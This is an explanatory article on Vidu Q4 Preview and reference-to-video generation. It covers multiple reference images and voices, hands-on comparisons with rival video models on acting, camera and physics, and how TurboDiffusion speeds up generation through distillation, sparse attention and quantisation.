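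Wang and colleagues balance the two with an extended form of classifier-free guidance:

ε̂ = ε(∅, ∅) + μ_1 · (ε(∅, I) − ε(∅, ∅)) + μ_2 · (ε(c, I) − ε(∅, I))

Each ε is the network's prediction when the prompt c and the reference images I are each either present or replaced by an empty input ∅. Raising μ_1 (mu) makes the clip follow the images more closely, and raising μ_2 does the same for the prompt. The network has to make three predictions at each step instead of two. Zhou and colleagues report that strong guidance from text and images together, as when μ_1 and μ_2 are both high, causes garish colours and flicker.

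With two or more people, the model may also blend their faces or swap their clothes. Wang and colleagues traced part of this to the autoencoder. Inside the transformer, the features of different reference pictures overlapped heavily, whereas DINOv3, a network trained to recognise images, separated them clearly. RefAlign therefore adds a term to the loss that pulls each subject's features towards DINOv3's features for the same subject and pushes them away from those for the others. It uses DINOv3 only during training, so generation takes no longer. RefAlign achieved the best total score on a public test of reference-to-video models. Commercial systems have the same problem, and Wang and colleagues show both copy-paste and blended subjects in clips from Kling, one of Vidu's rivals.

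Li and colleagues describe the MSR failures in more detail. Two characters of the same gender in similarly cut short jackets sometimes swapped or merged clothes, even when the jackets had different colours. A character in a grey jacket changed after turning round or after the camera cut away and back. In elaborate dresses, sleeves merged with skirts. Simple clothes, props and rooms often matched the references. The team kept no counts, so their observations don't show how often these failures happen.

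Zhou and colleagues say that existing systems sometimes leave out a subject entirely, and that many models do much worse with casual photographs in which the face is blurred, partly hidden or turned away.

### Reference images from Vidu 1.5 to Q4 Preview

Vidu 1.5 was the first version to keep several characters consistent. The limit of seven reference images stayed in place through Vidu Q3. Vidu's *API REFERENCE*, the change log for developers, lists that limit for Vidu 1.5, 2.0 and Q1 in its entry for 26 August 2025.

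A comparison from October 2025 shows why several references are useful. Zhang describes a scene in an electric car factory with a battery, a yellow robot arm bearing the logo of the manufacturer Siasun, and a screen with Chinese text. Q2 combined them all correctly. Google's Veo 3.1, which accepted up to three reference images, got the Chinese text wrong, and OpenAI's Sora 2 replaced the Siasun logo with Nissan's. One scene is too little evidence to judge how often each model succeeds.

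Developers using Vidu's software can also define a named subject with up to three pictures and a voice, then refer to it in the prompt by typing @ and the name. Three photographs grouped under one name are easier to interpret as one person than three separate photographs. Vidu's technical page *Video Generating* describes this feature, but it covers models only up to Q3, not Q4 Preview.

IT之家 lists only images and audio as references for Q4 Preview. Q2-pro, a version of the earlier Q2 model, has also accepted one or two short reference videos since January 2026, which can supply a movement as well as an appearance. ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0* (2026) describes a model that takes up to nine images, three videos and three audio clips, so Q4 Preview accepts more images but fewer kinds of reference. ByteDance rates its model first in its own reference-to-video tests but names consistency among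 several subjects as a weakness.

Q4 allows up to fifteen uploads, but it may not be able to keep fifteen subjects apart. In MSR's training data, 99.8% of the examples had between two and five reference pictures. MSR's public version accepts five, and Li and colleagues do not claim that it would work with more. Shengshu has not published the corresponding figures for Q4.

### What a reference voice controls

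A reference recording mainly fixes timbre, the quality that makes two people sound different even when they say the same words at the same pitch. Without a recording, the model may give the woman in the café a new voice in every clip. The prompt still determines what she says and how she says it, so the same voice can comfort someone in one clip and shout in the next. According to 看点时报, Q4 Preview users upload the recording, then assign a character and lines to it in the prompt.

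Vidu's earlier tools separated these settings too. Vidu says Shengshu added voice cloning and a speech generator with adjustable emotion, speed and tone on 30 October 2025. Two weeks later, developers could attach spoken lines to each subject in a video. Q4 Preview's three recordings can cover three characters, with one recording each. Copying a real person's voice raises legal questions.

There is no documentation of how well Q4 follows these recordings, but an audio extension of MSR suggests what could go wrong. Li and colleagues gave it two reference voices and stated in the prompt which speaker should have each voice. The model could follow the assignment, but some voices came out as a mixture of the reference and a voice the model had made up. Background noise in a recording carried over into the clip, and emotional speech sometimes sounded electronic. A clean recording is therefore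 a sensible precaution. A calm one may be too, since a model that copies noise could also copy the original speaker's mood.

### A café scene with six images

Suppose the woman in the red coat is Anna, her old friend is Lena, and the scene should end with both at a table by the window. Before generating any video, the user prepares and checks the references. EntityMem, a system described in *EntityBench* (2026), automates this step. It makes a portrait of every character and a wide view of every location, decides which objects need pictures, and verifies the results before the first clip.

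A common shortcut is to use the last frame of one clip as the reference for the next. *GroundShot* (2026) tested this with a Vidu model and found that choosing separate references for each person and object scored higher on all nine measures than reusing the last frame with a visible face. A last frame may show a character from the side, in evening light, with half her coat outside the picture, and any mistake in it carries over into the next clip.

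For the café, each reference has one main job:

| Reference | Job | Check in the finished clip |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1: Anna's face from the front and side | Anna's face | She looks the same after turning |
| Image 2: a long red coat | Anna's costume | Anna wears it throughout, and Lena never does |
| Image 3: Lena in a short green cardigan | Lena's face and clothes | Her face has not taken on Anna's features |
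| Image 4: the empty café | Room | Door, window and table are in the right places |
| Image 5: a blue teapot | Prop | Lena holds it, and there is only one |
| Image 6: two plain grey figures at the window table | End position | Both women sit where the figures sit, with no grey surfaces |
| Audio 1: Anna's voice | Anna's timbre | "You came back" is in this voice |
| Audio 2: Lena's voice | Lena's timbre | The reply is in this voice |

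The prompt then assigns the jobs and describes the action in order:

> Image 1 is Anna's face. Anna wears the coat in image 2. Image 3 shows Lena's face and clothes. The room is the café in image 4. Lena holds the teapot in image 5. Use image 6 only for where the women sit at the end, not for colour or style. Anna opens the door, sees Lena and stops. In the voice of audio 1, she says quietly, "You came back." Lena puts down the teapot and answers warmly in the voice of audio 2, "I never really left." They sit down facing each other at the window table. The camera moves slowly towards them at eye level.

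The exact way to refer to an image depends on the website or software. The costumes differ in cut as well as colour because jackets were swapped in the MSR tests. Image 1 combines two views, which leaves more of the fifteen places free. MV-S2V found that more views of a subject tend to make it more consistent, so another view of Anna might help if her face changes when she turns.

The checks resemble a method that *OmniVBench* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses to compare models. The test has 813 cases and 12,172 specific questions. Some questions rate from 1 to 5 how faithfully the video preserves a feature of a reference. Others rate from 1 to 3 whether the feature went to the right target without unwanted material from the same picture. A single score for resemblance could miss an error such as a red coat that is copied perfectly but appears on the wrong woman.

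The user can also use a failed check to decide what to change. If Lena appears in the red coat, the user can replace images 1 and 2 with one picture of Anna wearing it, so the model no longer has to combine her face and costume. If the grey figures show through, a pencil sketch or a clearer sentence in the prompt may help. Changing one reference at a time makes it easier to see what worked, although new starting noise also changes the clip.

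After testing Q4 Preview, 爱范儿's tester similarly found that giving each image a clear job mattered more than supplying many images. The tester used a character sheet to fix identity, a picture of the setting to establish the space, and pictures of key moments to give the action intermediate goals. Writing these jobs down let the tester see which references the model had used and which it had missed. The article reports no trial of the same scene with different numbers of images, so this is an experienced user's impression. Li and colleagues also organised their MSR prompts by image and role, but did not test whether every part of such a prompt is necessary.

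### RunningHub's tools for preparing references

RunningHub, which sells access to Q4 Preview, offers tools for making pictures like Image 6 in the café example. The description of these tools in 看点时报 is advertising and doesn't compare results with and without them.

A character editor changes a person's face, pose, styling and make-up in a still picture. The user can correct one part, such as the direction of the eyes, without regenerating the whole picture, and then use the result as a reference. Editing the portrait so that its pose is closer to the one in the scene could reduce copy-paste faults.

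The "3D director's stage" is a simple virtual set where the user places figures, resizes props, chooses a camera angle and exports the view as a reference picture. For the café, the picture would show who sits on the left and how far the table is from the door, which are awkward to describe in words.

RunningHub also has a plug-in for Blender, a free 3D graphics program. The user describes a scene in ordinary language, and the plug-in helps build it, animate it and move the camera. This produces a rough animation with untextured 3D models, which the user can import into RunningHub as a guide to movement and camera work. OmniVBench has a test category for such animations, called "greybox", in which a video model has to keep the layout and timing while adding the missing surfaces, faces and light.

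The launch reports don't mention reference videos, so it is unclear how much of such an animation Q4 Preview can use. A user could supply still frames from its beginning, middle and end as reference images. These would show where people stand at three moments, but the model would have to infer the timing and the movement between them from the prompt.

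## Acting, camera movement and effects in the first hands-on test

Reference images and recordings can determine how Anna looks and sounds, but how she behaves when she recognises Lena depends mostly on the prompt and the model. Shengshu markets Q4 Preview mainly on this kind of behaviour. Its slogan, 传神表现力, means something like "lifelike expressiveness". 网易's *中国视频模型Top 3，开始分道而战* (2026), a favourable article by the technology outlet Zhidx, gives the fullest account of what the slogan covers.

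The claim about acting is that a character who hears a line, sees something or makes a decision reacts continuously, with the emotion spreading from the face to the whole body. The camera can follow, circle, approach, retreat, rise and rotate, with almost no jumps or spatial errors even when a character turns round or passes behind something. 中金在线 also reports better cuts between shots. Explosions, smoke and fireworks change the light around them, spread with the movement and stay in time with the characters.

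These launch texts give no measurements for any of this. The best evidence so far comes from two hands-on tests, one published on launch day and the other in mid-November.

### How the two tests worked

The tester at 爱范儿 (ifanr) treated the model as an actor at an audition and described ten clips, several of them modelled on well-known films and games. The article's headline mentions a dance by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but that clip is not among the ten. ifanr had early access to the model and offered readers an invitation code, which are reasons for caution, although the article does criticise the model. The article also doesn't test any other model on the same prompts.

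A bigger problem is that the article gives no count of discarded clips, so readers can't tell whether a published clip was the first attempt or the tenth. If one clip in five turns out well, a tester who makes ten clips of a scene has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one good one, while a user who makes a single clip has a 20% chance.

A test of the rival Kling 4.0 shows why such a count is useful. In *实测可灵4.0*, 李 (2026) asked for a 15-second dance in which the performer strikes drums with the ends of her long silk sleeves. Seven or eight rounds of prompt changes produced no version in which she did this throughout. In some versions she hit the drums with her hands, in others she only turned slowly on the spot, and sometimes the drums moved. Kling did much better with a dance from *Singin' in the Rain*, and the first version looked best. Showing only that clip would have given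 readers a very different impression of the model.

In November, DoNews tested Q4 Preview, Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0 and Wan 3.0 on the same prompts, a comparison missing from 爱范儿's test. DoNews describes one clip per model for each prompt, so large failures are informative, but small differences between models could be luck.

### Reactions and changes of emotion

A single frame can show a sad face, but a character becomes sad over time, in stages that have to come in a believable order. When Anna enters the café, for example, she might stop, see Lena and only then begin to smile. If she smiled first, the performance would be wrong, even though every frame could still look perfect.

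The prompt gives the model little information about timing. "She is surprised to see an old friend" specifies an emotion but not how long the pause should last or whether the eyes move before the head, so the model has to infer these details from patterns in its training videos. Several changes of emotion in one clip are harder, because each has to start and finish within a few seconds and lead into the next.

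Researchers have begun to measure this. *PersonaShot* (2026), a benchmark for stories told over several shots, has four criteria for emotion:

- The face looks natural.
- Its movements are coherent, neither abrupt nor frozen.
- The kind and strength of the emotion fit the event.
- The emotion develops sensibly over the whole story.

A language model adapted for this purpose does the judging, using frame-by-frame measurements of facial action units (small movements such as raising the inner eyebrows) as well as a general impression of the face.

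*LPM 1.0* (2026), a paper on generating character performances, introduces a test that also checks whether expressions, glances and movements follow the order in the prompt. Its labels distinguish 78 emotions and 18 states of gaze and tears. *EmoTrace-Bench* (2026) tests only emotional expression, with varied cues and intensity, but it covers text-to-video, which the launch reports do not list for Q4 Preview.

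Good evidence for Shengshu's claim would come from running the same emotional scene several times on Q4 Preview and its rivals, then having viewers who did not know which model made each clip judge the order, timing and strength of the reactions. 爱范儿's three acting scenes are much weaker evidence, but they usefully vary in difficulty.

The first scene is set in a dark blue palace in the style of *Dune*. A queen goes from shock to fear and anger, and the scene ends on a look. Nobody walks or fights, so the 16 seconds depend almost entirely on two alternating close-ups. The tester found the result weaker than the original with human actors but praised the order of the queen's reactions. She listens, pauses, looks away and then slowly turns her head back, as an actor might when playing someone realising the truth.

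The second imitates a scene from Stephen Chow's *King of Comedy* that, according to 爱范儿, the Beijing Film Academy uses in teaching. A man calls out to a woman on a street after rain. She turns and answers with a laugh, walks away, and breaks down alone in the back of a taxi. Q4 Preview produced every stage from laughter to tears, but the tester found the pacing unnatural.

In the last of the three, a wounded soldier says "not my vision" and the camera stays on his tired, watchful face. The tester found this restrained performance much more natural, though a face that barely changes gives the model fewer chances to get the timing wrong. The stitched scars around his eyes remained recognisable at several points in the clip, which is a good sign for consistency but little evidence about the acting.

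DoNews set a harder task, inspired by another scene from *King of Comedy*. A poor young man cries at his table, sees that his lottery ticket has won, laughs through his tears, notices that the ticket has expired, and ends with a bitter smile. The prompt gave each of the four stages a range of seconds. Seedance 2.5 did best, with finely controlled facial movements and the most convincing final smile. Kling 4.0 distorted the face during the joyful stage. In Q4 Preview's clip, the man's hands began to shake too early, but the testers praised the way his eyes suddenly went blank during the collapse.

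Both tests found convincing moments but also faulty timing in the scenes where emotions changed most sharply. Two teams reached this result independently with different prompts, which makes it somewhat more credible. It suggests that users are safer giving each clip one main change of emotion and joining the clips afterwards. In the café scene, for example, Anna's recognition and her later tears could be separate clips.

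The DoNews testers had also compared Q4 Preview with the older Seedance 2.0 in mid-October, using an animated quarrel between a couple. Both models delivered all the requested dialogue. Seedance added a telling gesture by having the girlfriend pound the bed as she pleads with her boyfriend. Q4 Preview had the stronger style, close to that of a Japanese comedy cartoon. The testers also gave Q4 Preview a recording of a girlish voice and found that the character's voice matched it.

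The creator 森海荧光 used Q4 Preview for a longer example, the short film 《青山》, about an old general who gives his life to save the people of a besieged city. 网易 reports that the general's face stayed the same in close-ups and against the light, and suggests that his white hair, wrinkles and beard gave the model stable features to follow. A young face with few distinguishing marks would be a stricter test.

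### A consistent space for a moving camera

When a real camera moves sideways, near objects shift further across the picture than distant ones. For a simple camera, the shift is

Δx = f · b / Z

where b is the distance the camera moves, Z is the distance from the camera to the object, and f is the focal length expressed in pixels. With f = 1000 and a camera that moves half a metre, Anna, two metres away, shifts by 250 pixels. The café wall ten metres away shifts by 50. If both shifted by the same amount, the café would look like a flat photograph.

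The video models described earlier have to learn the right shifts from videos, because they have no built-in floor plan of the café and do not apply this formula. They also have to generate what was hidden. As the camera circles Anna, the counter behind her comes into view, and it has to match what the clip has already shown of the room. A cut to another angle is harder because no frames in between connect the two views.

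*CT-1* (2026), a paper on camera control, reports that current video models respond weakly to descriptions of camera movement. A prompt for the camera to move backwards and to the right at once often produced an almost motionless view. The room easily stays consistent when the camera is static, so a test of stability should also check that the camera moved as requested.

*OmniCamera* (2026) tested how accurately video models follow camera instructions given as text. The older model AnimateDiff scored 19.3% and a general-purpose version of Alibaba's Wan scored 31.4%. Wan2.2-Fun-Camera, which specialises in camera control, scored 68.8%, but it could perform only simple movements such as turning the camera sideways or up and down. These are open models from before Q4 Preview, so the results indicate how hard the task is but don't apply to Shengshu's model.

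ByteDance tested commercial systems for its *Seedance 2.0* report of April 2026. Two of the thirty categories match Shengshu's claims:

| Model | Advanced camera movement | Cinematic visual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 3.77 | 3.79 |
| Kling 3.0 | 3.23 | 3.00 |
| Kling 2.6 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Veo 3.1 | 2.80 | 2.82 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 2.58 | 2.57 |
| Seedance 1.5 | 2.31 | 2.57 |

Higher scores are better. ByteDance was grading its own model against competitors, and Seedance 2.0 came first or joint first in all thirty categories, so the ranking is somewhat suspect. Still, ByteDance went from the lowest score for camera movement with Seedance 1.5 to the highest with Seedance 2.0, which is a reason not to judge Q4 by older Vidu models.

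爱范儿 relied on spectacular camera flights to test Q4 Preview itself. Two were escapes. One is explicitly in first-person view, as if from a small racing drone, and the camera rolls sharply as it flies out of a sandworm's mouth. The tester found that the camera still headed for the same bright gap between the teeth, and that the picture brightened as the exit came into view. In the other, an ancient ship flees from a one-eyed giant. The final cut, from the giant's arm blocking out the sky to an open golden sea, shows that the danger is over.

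The most complex camera movement was in a scene of three giant mechanical sandworms charging. The camera starts at chest height in a fleeing crowd, swings round to the side of the leading worm and then climbs to the rider on top. This tests depth better than a rolling camera, which turns the whole picture without shifting near objects relative to distant ones. The tester called the sense of direction and the stability of the main subject clear strengths of the model, but judged them by eye, and the article does not compare the camera's path with the one in the prompt.

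爱范儿 tested the same abilities with two moving people by scripting a fight between the heroes of the games *Black Myth: Wukong* and *Phantom Blade Zero* in a ruined temple during a storm. The sequence included a sliding lunge, a block with a long staff, a sweep from behind, a leap over the staff and a final pursuit. The model showed the scripted moves from different camera angles. The tester was surprised that it did not keep cutting to close-ups, which AI fight scenes commonly use to hide where the fighters are standing. With both fighters in view, a viewer can notice if one suddenly changes place.

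The tester also named two general faults, weak control over visual style and invented details, but did not link them to particular clips. Consistent style matters in a serial because a scene that drifts from muted to bright colours will not match the clips around it.

### Explosions, water and light

An explosion that looks good on its own can still look pasted onto the scene. Real fire lights everything near it, and the light a surface receives from a small source falls with the square of the distance. If a flame is two metres from Anna and six metres from Lena, Anna gets nine times as much light. As the flame dies down, the glow on both faces and in the café window has to fade too, and smoke drifting between Anna and Lena should partly hide what is behind it.

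Film studios compute these effects in 3D software, which stores the position of every light. A model like those described earlier has no such record. It generates the flame and the glow as parts of the same picture, and attention has to link the flame to a face elsewhere in the frame. A viewer can cover the explosion with a hand and check whether the faces still brighten at the right moment and from the right side.

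The tester thought 爱范儿's effects clips did well on this point. In one, the camera climbs a wave about a kilometre high at sunset, passes around the curling water and descends on the other side. Streaks in the water stretch along the face of the wave, and reflections change as the view tilts. The article describes an escape from a space station, with an explosion and a black hole, only as clean and crisp. A third clip goes through a narrow ice crevasse and underwater into an open underground sea, where a glowing creature shaped like a ray grows from a dark outline into the main subject. More generally, the tester found that fire lit the characters, smoke blocked the view, and the giant in the ship scene changed the light around it.

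These scenes are impressive, but viewers would miss errors in them that they would notice in a glass of water, because few people know how a kilometre-high wave reflects a sunset. The tester acknowledged that hardly any of the chosen effects were ordinary.

DoNews tested a much smaller light source in a scene where a man in a dark room moves a lighter around his face and then blows it out. Seedance 2.5 produced the most realistic shadows as the flame passed from one cheek to the other. Kling 4.0 did well at first, but when the lighter moved under the chin, the light on the head changed about a second late. The delay ruins a quiet scene like this one, though it might go unnoticed among explosions.

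Benchmarks treat such errors as a different kind of fault from blur or flicker. *VBench-2.0* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes superficial faithfulness, such as sharp pictures and basic agreement with the prompt, from intrinsic faithfulness, which includes realistic physics, human movement and common sense. It has 18 measures in five groups because a model can do well on the first kind and badly on the second, as when it generates a 4K explosion with the wrong shadows.

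Progress on physics has been fast. In ByteDance's tests, Seedance 1.5 scored only 1.69 for physical feedback, and *Seedance 2.0* reports that the next model scored more than 1.5 points higher.

### Punches, steel balls and spaghetti

Q4 Preview had more trouble in the DoNews rounds where objects touch. One round was an office fight in the style of the *Ip Man* films, between two characters from a television drama. Q4 Preview followed most of the long prompt, including a blocked folder, a plausible slap and a final sneer. But its rapid punches lacked force, and a pair of glasses grew an extra arm in mid-air. Seedance 2.5's version was the most convincing, especially in how the cheek gave way under the slap. In Kling 4.0's version, the glasses' clear lenses broke into black pieces, and Wan 3.0 turned the slap into a punch.

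A punch is difficult to generate because the second body's reaction has to match the first body's movement. If the fist stops at the right place but the coat doesn't crease and the body doesn't rock back, the blow looks weak. The ByteDance scores also suggest that physical action is difficult, as Kling 3.0 received 3.64 for emotion and expression but only 2.86 for intense sports motion. Shengshu's marketing presents acting and action together, but a model can be considerably better at one than the other.

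Q4 Preview did better with a long list of actions that required little force. DoNews asked for a dance battle in nine consecutive steps between the chip executives Jensen Huang and Lisa Su. Q4 Preview fitted all nine into its 16-second limit, while Kling 4.0 left one out. However, Q4 Preview's people looked slightly less real than the other models', and the illuminated sign at the end turned into meaningless characters.

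The model also did well in a fruit-stall scene built from several reference pictures, where the testers found only the sunshade wrong. A young man on a moped reacted with surprise to the argument in front of him, though the prompt had not specified this. His reaction supports the acting claim better than many of the close-ups do, because the model had to connect a bystander with an event elsewhere in the scene.

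The correct motion of Newton's cradle, a row of steel balls hanging on threads, is known. If one ball strikes the row at speed v, one ball of the same mass leaves the other end at almost the same speed, and the middle balls should barely move. Two balls leaving at v/2 would carry the same momentum, since 2 · m · v/2 = mv, but they would have only half the kinetic energy.

Kling 4.0 came closest to this. Seedance 2.5 moved the balls too slowly but otherwise got them broadly right. In Q4 Preview's clip, two balls overlapped, and after a normal start the balls began to fly about at around five seconds. Wan 3.0 failed from the beginning. The weakness seen with the Newton's cradle could also affect things more common in short dramas, such as a falling cup or a closing door.

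The spaghetti round was closer to everyday use. The prompt asked for a woman to wind pasta round a fork, put it in her mouth and pull out an empty fork. None of the four models wound the pasta properly. Seedance 2.5 and Wan 3.0 turned the fork in pasta that was already coiled, and Kling 4.0 skipped the winding, though its movements looked natural. Q4 Preview made the most obvious mistake. The fork didn't pick up a coil from the plate, but one appeared on it a second later as the woman raised it. An editor could hide the jump by cutting to her face before she lifts the fork.

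## How generation is made faster

When spaghetti appears on a fork from nowhere, the user will usually run the prompt again, and each new attempt repeats the whole computation. Faster generation shortens the wait and makes failed clips cheaper. The time a diffusion model needs is roughly:

generation time ≈ number of steps × time per step + time for encoding the prompt and decoding the latent

Before any acceleration, the steps take up nearly all of the generation time. Developers can reduce the number of steps or the computation each one requires, and the fastest systems do both.

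### How many tokens a clip contains

The time per step depends mainly on how many tokens the transformer has to process. Shengshu has not published this number for Q4 Preview, but open models give an idea of the scale. Their autoencoders typically divide the number of frames by 4 and the width and height by 8. The transformer then groups 2 by 2 positions into one token, so each token covers 16 by 16 pixels over four frames.

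The 384 frames of a 16-second clip become 96 time slices. A 1080p frame is 1920 pixels wide and 1080 high, which gives 120 tokens per row and 67.5 rows, rounded up to 68. Each slice therefore has 120 × 68 = 8,160 tokens, and the clip has about 783,000.

| Picture size | Tokens per slice | Tokens in 16 seconds | Attention work (540P = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 540P | 2,040 | 195,840 | 1 |
| 720P | 3,600 | 345,600 | 3 |
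| 1080p | 8,160 | 783,360 | 16 |
| 4K | 32,400 | 3,110,400 | 252 |

The last column rises steeply because attention compares every token with every other. N tokens require N² comparisons, or about 614 billion for the 1080p clip, and the transformer repeats them in every layer and at every step. At 540p, the clip has a quarter as many tokens, so it needs a sixteenth as many comparisons.

The transformer's other layers process each token separately, so their computation grows only in proportion to N. In a common layout with d numbers per token, attention needs about 2N²d multiplications per layer and everything else needs about 12Nd². The ratio of attention to everything else is therefore N/(6d). If d is 5,000, the two are equal at 30,000 tokens. The 1080p clip has 26 times that many, so attention would account for about 96% of the multiplications.

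Longer clips have the same effect as larger pictures. A 16-second clip has 96 slices and a 5-second clip has 30, so the longer clip needs about ten times as much attention work, though it is only 3.2 times as long. Making three 5-second clips and joining them would take much less computation, but the model could not use attention to keep the coat or the room the same across the joins.

### Distillation to a few steps

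An undistilled model works in many small steps because its early estimates are blurred. Distillation trains a second model, the student, to produce in a few steps what the original model, the teacher, produces in many.

One family of methods trains the student for consistency. The teacher's steps trace a path from a particular block of starting noise to a finished clip. Every point on that path leads to the same clip, so the student should give the same answer at all of them:

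f(x_t, t) = f(x_s, s), with f(x_0, 0) = x_0

Here f is the student's estimate of the finished clip, and x_t and x_s are two points on the same path with noise levels t and s. Under the second condition, a clean clip needs no change. Training compares the student's estimates at two neighbouring points on a path and adjusts the student until they agree. Near the clean end, the estimate is easy because the input is already close to the finished clip. Training gradually extends this agreement towards the noisy end, until the student can turn pure noise into a clip in one step.

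A single jump usually leaves visible errors. The software can add some noise to the result and have the student jump again from this lower noise level, which can correct errors in faces and fine textures. Models distilled this way typically use up to four steps.

*TurboDiffusion* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a method of this kind called rCM, short for score-regularised continuous-time consistency. "Continuous-time" means that the neighbouring points are infinitely close together, so training uses the rate of change along the path. "Score-regularised" means that training also compares the student's own output with what the teacher's predictions make likely. A consistency loss alone tends to leave fine detail soft, and this extra signal counteracts that.

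With rCM, the team reduced the number of steps from 100 to 3 or 4. Three steps need about 3% of the computation. However, the student model has fewer chances to correct an early mistake. Distilled models can also produce less varied results, so a user who runs the same prompt again, hoping for a better reaction from Anna, may get a similar one.

### Sparse and linear attention

Most of the 614 billion comparisons barely affect the result. A token on Anna's sleeve depends heavily on the rest of her coat and on the same sleeve a moment earlier, but hardly at all on the café ceiling. Sparse attention skips the weak pairs. Calculating every pair to find the weak ones would save no computation, so these methods usually group the tokens into blocks, compare the blocks roughly, and calculate in full only the pairs of blocks that seem most relevant.

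TurboDiffusion keeps the top 10% of links between tokens. In the 1080p example, each token would then draw on about 78,000 others instead of 783,000. Dropping the other 90% entirely might lose a weak but useful link, such as the one between the coat in second 2 and the coat in second 14. Zhang and colleagues therefore use Sparse-Linear Attention (SLA), which adds linear attention, an approximation that takes less computation.

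Ordinary attention, leaving out a constant, calculates

softmax(Q Kᵀ) V

Q, K and V are tables with one row per token. Each row of Q is a query, each row of K is a key to match queries against, and each row of V is the information the token can pass on. The N² comparisons produce Q Kᵀ, which contains a score for every pair of tokens. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

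Linear attention replaces the softmax with a simpler function φ (phi), applied to Q and K separately:

φ(Q) (φ(K)ᵀ V)

Because of the brackets, the software first multiplies φ(K)ᵀ by V, which gives a small table whose size doesn't depend on the number of tokens. It then applies each query to that table, so doubling the length of the clip only doubles the work. (This description omits a division that keeps the weights adding up to 1.) But the table blends all the tokens together, so a query can no longer pick out one of them precisely. SLA uses exact attention for the pairs that matter most and the blended table for weaker ones.

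Switching a trained model to this scheme loses some quality, because the model learned to use all the pairs. Zhang and colleagues replace full attention with SLA and then train the model further so that it adapts.

### Eight-bit arithmetic

Neural networks commonly store each number in 16 bits. Quantisation reduces this to 8 or fewer, which saves memory and lets graphics chips use faster circuits. TurboDiffusion converts both the parameters and the values passing through the linear layers (the large matrix multiplications outside attention) to 8-bit whole numbers. This roughly halves the size of the model, from about 28 gigabytes to 14 for a model with 14 billion parameters.

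The conversion divides each number by a scale and rounds the result to a whole number. If the largest parameter in a group is 0.8 and the whole numbers go up to 127, the scale is 0.8/127, or about 0.0063. A parameter of 0.03 then becomes 5, which the software later reads as 0.0315. If the group also contained a single parameter of 8, the scale would be ten times as large and 0.03 would round to 0. Zhang and colleagues give each block of 128 by 128 numbers its own scale, so an extreme value can cause small ones to round to 0 only within its own block.

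Attention has its own low-precision method, SageAttention2++, which speeds up each comparison. SLA reduces the number of comparisons, so the two gains multiply. The team combined them in SageSLA, a program for Nvidia chips.

Once attention is faster, the linear layers can take up most of a step, so it helps to speed them up too. In an example with assumed numbers, attention takes 80% of a step's time and the linear layers take the rest. If sparse attention removes nine tenths of the attention time, the step takes 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.28 of its original time, making it 3.6 times as fast. Doubling the speed of the linear layers as well reduces the time to 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18 of the original, making the step 5.6 times as fast as it was originally.

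### TurboDiffusion's speed tests

TurboDiffusion is the closest published evidence on how Shengshu might speed up its models. Its researchers come from Tsinghua, Shengshu and the University of California, Berkeley, and Jun Zhu, Shengshu's founder, is the corresponding author. They tested it on four versions of Wan, Alibaba's open model, not on Vidu.

Training has two parts, which can run in parallel. One adapts the original model to SLA, and the other distils it with rCM. The team then merges the two sets of parameter changes into a single model. In the simplest form of such a merger, the software adds both sets to the original parameters:

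θ_fast = θ_original + Δθ_SLA + Δθ_rCM

The training clips can be real or generated, so a developer without the original training data could use the model's own output. Quantisation comes last, when the finished model runs. The team also rewrote several smaller operations to make them faster.

All the main tests used 5-second clips and a single RTX 5090, an Nvidia graphics card for gaming computers. The comparison included Wan's official software and FastVideo, a rival open acceleration system.

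| Model | Official software | FastVideo | TurboDiffusion | Gain over official software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1, 1.3 billion parameters, 480P | 184 s | 5.3 s | 1.9 s | 97 times |
| Wan2.1, 14 billion, 480P | 1,676 s | 26.3 s | 9.9 s | 169 times |
| Wan2.1, 14 billion, 720P | 4,767 s | 72.6 s | 24 s | 199 times |
| Wan2.2 image-to-video, 14 billion, 720P | 4,549 s | not available | 38 s | 120 times |

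The largest speedup cut generation time from 79 minutes to 24 seconds. Wan2.2 sped up less because it uses separate networks for high and low noise levels, and the measured time includes switching between them.

The official times fit the token calculation. A 720P frame has about 2.25 times as many pixels as a 480P frame, and the same Wan2.1 model took 2.8 times as long at 720P. Generation time therefore grew faster than the number of tokens but slower than its square, as expected when attention is a large part of the computation but not all of it.

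If the official times are for 100 steps, distillation accounts for most of the speedup, roughly a factor of 33, by cutting the steps to 3. The rest comes from making each step faster, and this gain grew with model size and resolution. Each step ran roughly three times as fast in the small model, five times as fast in the large model at 480P, and six times as fast in the large model at 720P.

FastVideo also used 3 steps and skipped 80% of the attention work. It was 66 times as fast as the official software at 720P. TurboDiffusion is therefore about three times as fast as FastVideo, a much smaller speedup than its headline figure.

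A user would wait longer than the reported times. Zhang and colleagues left out the time needed to encode the prompt and decode the latent. A decoder that took 5 seconds would add only 0.1% to the 79-minute job but 21% to the 24-second one. The researchers also used 3 steps in the tests, although they recommend 4 for consistently good quality. With 4 steps, the 24 seconds would become about 32, and the speedup would fall to roughly 150 times.

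The speedup also depends on the hardware. The team saw substantial but smaller gains on the RTX 4090, an older gaming card, and the H100, a data-centre chip. Commercial video services typically run on data-centre chips, and their models are often distilled already. A company that adopted TurboDiffusion would therefore speed up its existing service by much less than a factor of 200.

### How much quality the acceleration costs

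Zhang and colleagues call the loss of quality negligible. Their evidence is 25 sets of still frames from 22 prompts, printed in rows so readers can compare the versions. The prompts include difficult subjects, such as a cat thrown from a surfboard into the water and a sword melting into liquid metal. But they report no benchmark scores or viewer votes, and they don't explain how they chose the examples.

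Still frames can reveal a distorted hand or a missing object, but not flicker, jerky movement or a smile that comes half a second too early, which are the faults that matter most in a model marketed for its acting. The tests also included no dialogue and no scenes built from several reference pictures, so it is unclear whether a model accelerated in this way would keep Anna and Lena distinct or keep their lips in sync with their voices.

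The claim is easy to check because the team published the accelerated models with the code. A blind comparison of moving clips, with the same prompts and starting noise for both versions, would be much stronger evidence. Generating several clips per prompt would also show whether the fast model produces less varied clips. Testing each method separately would show whether a fault came from too few steps, missing attention pairs or rounding.

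### Generating small and enlarging later

Reducing the number of tokens can save more computation than any of the methods for making attention faster. One way is to compress the video more strongly before the transformer processes it. An autoencoder that divides each side of the frame by 16 instead of 8, as one version of Wan2.2 does, leaves a quarter of the tokens if the patch size stays the same. The decoder then has to reconstruct the picture from less information.

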